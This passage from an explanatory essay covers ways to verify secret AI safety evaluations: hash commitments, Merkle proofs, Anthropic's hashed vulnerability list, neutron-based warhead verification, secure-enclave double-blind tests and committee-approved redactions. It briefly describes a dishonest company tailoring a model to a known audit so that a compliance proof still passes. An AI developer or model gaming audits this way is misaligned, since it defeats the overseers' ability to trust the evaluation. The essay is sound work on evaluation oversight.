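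2. After the trial, it does the same with the full record.
3. In a closed hearing, it gives both files and both random numbers to the judge or a cleared expert.
4. The reader recomputes the fingerprints and compares them with the published ones.

*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) describes the two properties that make this work. A commitment is hiding if it reveals nothing about the file, and binding if nobody can feasibly match it to a different file. The random number keeps short files hidden. Without it, a company that suspected the file contained only the word "biology" or "hacking" could fingerprint both words and see which one matched.

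The board can also reveal one entry and keep the rest secret. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) uses a Merkle tree, which fingerprints every entry, then combines the fingerprints in pairs until only one remains. To prove that a model version comes from the committed record without revealing the transcript, the board would show the company that entry and some intermediate fingerprints, about ten for a record of a thousand entries. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a template for reporting AI tests, already asks evaluators to note commitments such as hashes of test plans they registered privately.

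Anthropic used commitments on a large scale in 2026. It uses its models to look for security flaws in open-source software, and describing an unrepaired flaw could help attackers. The company therefore publishes a hash for each finding it has reported or plans to report. It adds the severity once it has told the software's maintainers, and names the project and type of flaw when a disclosure period ends. The list had 7,349 entries on 2 November. Withdrawn entries stay on the list, so outsiders can see that the company dropped them.

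The commitment dates on the list come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the company computed or posted the hash. A board should therefore file its hashes with a court or another body that records the date independently.

The other limit is that a fingerprint doesn't show whether the finding behind it is correct. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the models' findings and confirmed 94.2%, leaving 367 unconfirmed. A commitment to the invented trial would show that nobody had altered the record, but not that 30 people per group were enough. The board could also commit to several test plans and later reveal only the one that suited its result, so it should have to number its commitments and account for each one.

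### Checking a warhead without seeing inside it

A commitment still requires somebody to read the secret file. A zero-knowledge proof can convince a checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Researchers have applied the idea to nuclear disarmament, where an inspector needs to confirm that an object is a real warhead but must not learn how it works.

In 2014 the physicists Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston and the computer scientist Boaz Barak proposed testing whether an object is a genuine warhead by comparing it with one the inspector already trusts. A beam of neutrons passes through each one and strikes detectors behind it. Normally this would form an image of the design, so the host country secretly preloads the detectors with the negative of that image. For example, if 300 neutrons should reach one spot and 450 another, the host preloads those spots with 700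 and 550. A genuine warhead brings both to 1,000. Apart from random noise, the inspector sees a uniform field and learns nothing about the design.

The host might try to cheat by loading the detectors with a negative that matches a fake. To prevent this, the inspector decides at random which detectors go behind which object. Detectors prepared for the fake would show a mismatch behind the real warhead, so the host has at best an even chance of avoiding detection in each round. Repeated rounds make it very unlikely that the host will avoid detection in all of them.

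In 2016 Sébastien Philippe, Glaser, Goldston and a colleague built a version of the system and tested it on small metal cubes, using detectors that registered neutrons as bubbles. The measurements showed when two arrangements of cubes differed, but gave no image of the arrangement when the two matched. The experiment showed that the physics works, but it did not involve a real warhead or a suspicious government.

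The method tests whether two objects are the same. The board must decide whether a model gives serious help with a weapon, and there is no trusted example of "serious help" to compare it with. Digital zero-knowledge proofs could establish narrower facts, such as that the committed results contain 18 and 12 successes, or that a particular model produced a particular answer. They could not show that the volunteers' task was a good stand-in for making a virus.

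A test can also fail if the company sees the audit data before it commits to a model. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* describes a procedure with this order, in which a customer uses a proof to check that a company still uses the model an auditor approved. A dishonest company could build a model to suit the audit, and the proof would still be valid because the company would be using that model.

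### Running the test again

A challenger's expert could learn more by repeating the test. The simplest arrangement is a guarded room with an offline computer, like the ones where experts read a rival's source code. The company's cleared biologist would bring the version of the model it wants to release, and the board would bring its questions. She would see within hours whether the model gave the dangerous answer, though she could not tell the company what the answer was.

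That arrangement requires the board to trust her with its questions. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe a way to run a secret test on a secret model without either side seeing what the other brings. They use a secure enclave, which is a protected part of a computer that encrypts everything in its memory, so even the owner of the machine can't read it. The procedure has five main steps:

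1. One side starts the enclave, usually on a rented cloud computer.
2. The enclave's chip signs a fingerprint of the software it is running, and both sides check that this is the software they agreed on.
3. The developer uploads its model and the evaluator uploads its questions, both in encrypted form.
4. Each side reviews the other's code. Either may hide some of it, provided the hidden part uses only approved functions that cannot send data out.
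5. The enclave runs the test, releases the agreed results and shuts down.

In a pilot published in November 2026, AVERI, a research institute that studies AI auditing, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite this way, using unpublished questions on subjects that included biological weapons and cyberattacks. Singapore's AI safety institute ran its own secret questions on the same model. An earlier trial in 2024, with Anthropic and the British institute, used only the old GPT-2 model and five rows of test data.

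The pilot still required a lot of trust in Google. AVERI agreed to go ahead without inspecting some of the code that ran the model, because it was proprietary. Google's own service verified the chip's signature, and many of the paper's authors work for Google. The largest models also need many linked machines, a setup the team has not yet tried. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review were bigger obstacles than computing power. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a list of research priorities from an international conference, had already called for work on secure infrastructure for outside audits.

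An enclave would be most useful to the invented company if the board's questions came from an ally or a private laboratory that refused to show them to anyone. But somebody still has to judge whether the model's answers are dangerous, and in the pilot AVERI's staff read them. A computer also can't repeat a trial with 60 volunteers. The board would have to recruit new people, which could take months, because the original volunteers have already practised the task.

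Repeating a test also doesn't correct a flaw in its design. If the stand-in task is much easier than making a virus, a second trial will exaggerate the danger just as the first one did.

### Deciding what to withhold

Somebody has to decide which details are too dangerous to disclose, and the board has an interest in that decision. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposed in July that a committee should approve each restriction. The proposal concerns researchers who withhold parts of their own studies, but a regulator could adopt it. The committee would include the lead researcher, an independent safety reviewer and an outside expert, and would have to complete and sign a five-part template:

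1. Who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale.
2. How plausible this is and how much harm it would do.
3. Whether redaction, summarising or controlled access would reduce the danger.
4. How much the committee will disclose, and to whom.
5. A date or condition for reconsidering the restriction.

A missing answer would be a reason to refuse the restriction. A public log would list the committee's members, the type of material they withheld and the date for reconsidering the restriction. Anyone could object that the restriction was too broad, that the committee was not independent enough, or that the date had passed. A new committee would then review the decision, and at least half of its members must not have taken part in the original decision.

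The invented company would receive a dated decision by named people instead of one sentence of regret. But the lead researcher helps judge the secrecy of his own work, and up to half of the second committee could be defending their earlier decision. A regulator should exclude the researcher and those members. The company would also have only a short log entry on which to base its objection, so it would still need a technical gist or a cleared expert.

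The template calls for an estimate of the likely harm, but that estimate doesn't settle how much harm is acceptable. Two members could agree that the invented trial's range runs from minus 5 to plus 45 points and still disagree about the ban, as the flu board's members did over Fouchier's paper. Better statistics would narrow the range, but a legislature or an accountable official would still have to decide how much harm to accept.

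### Secrets and bans that run out

Some evidence is dangerous only for a while. The Frontier Model Forum suggests sharing a model's specific weakness more widely once the developer has fixed it, or after a set time such as 12 months. Navaie proposes that researchers announce at the start that they are withholding something and why, then release it when the risk falls.

A fixed delay before disclosure works only if people use the time to fix the problem. By 2 November, Anthropic knew of repairs for 629 of the 5,087 flaws it had reported, about one in eight, though there may have been little time to repair some of the others. There may never be a fix for a method of spreading a virus, so the board should set a date to review the secrecy rather than a date to end it.

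An expiry date for the ban would help the company sooner. The ban might lapse after six months unless the board renewed it on current evidence. By then, volunteers with only the internet might do better than 12 in 30, because search engines increasingly include AI answers, or a model already on sale might give the same help. To renew the ban, the board would have to show that the company's model still added to the help available elsewhere.

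Officials can renew a ban as a matter of routine, so each renewal should require a new comparison as well as a new signature. But if the ban expires automatically, the company could release a dangerous model because an official missed a deadline. A safer rule would require an urgent hearing when the ban is about to lapse and extend it for a few weeks at most while a judge decides.

### When a summary could help an attacker

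The strongest objection to this disclosure is that attackers can also read the summaries. The Frontier Model Forum warns that reporting on these tests may increase the risks they measure by drawing attention to how someone could misuse AI. If a gist named the laboratory step where novices improved most, an attacker would know what to ask a similar model. If the board published a gist for every model, including those it approved, an attacker could rank the models by how much they could help.

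This is a good reason to give the company more detail than the public, and to release some details only to the company's cleared expert, but a weak one for withholding the number of volunteers or the width of an interval. A very large effect might make the model worth stealing, so the board may need to keep the size of the effect out of public reports, but it could still tell the company.

Bostrom noted that concealment can also draw attention. Using a form with the same public fields for every model would reduce that risk. For an idea hazard, where even naming the task would reveal too much, the company's copy could omit the task but include the numbers. The company could then point out that each group had only 30 volunteers, even without knowing what they had tried to do.
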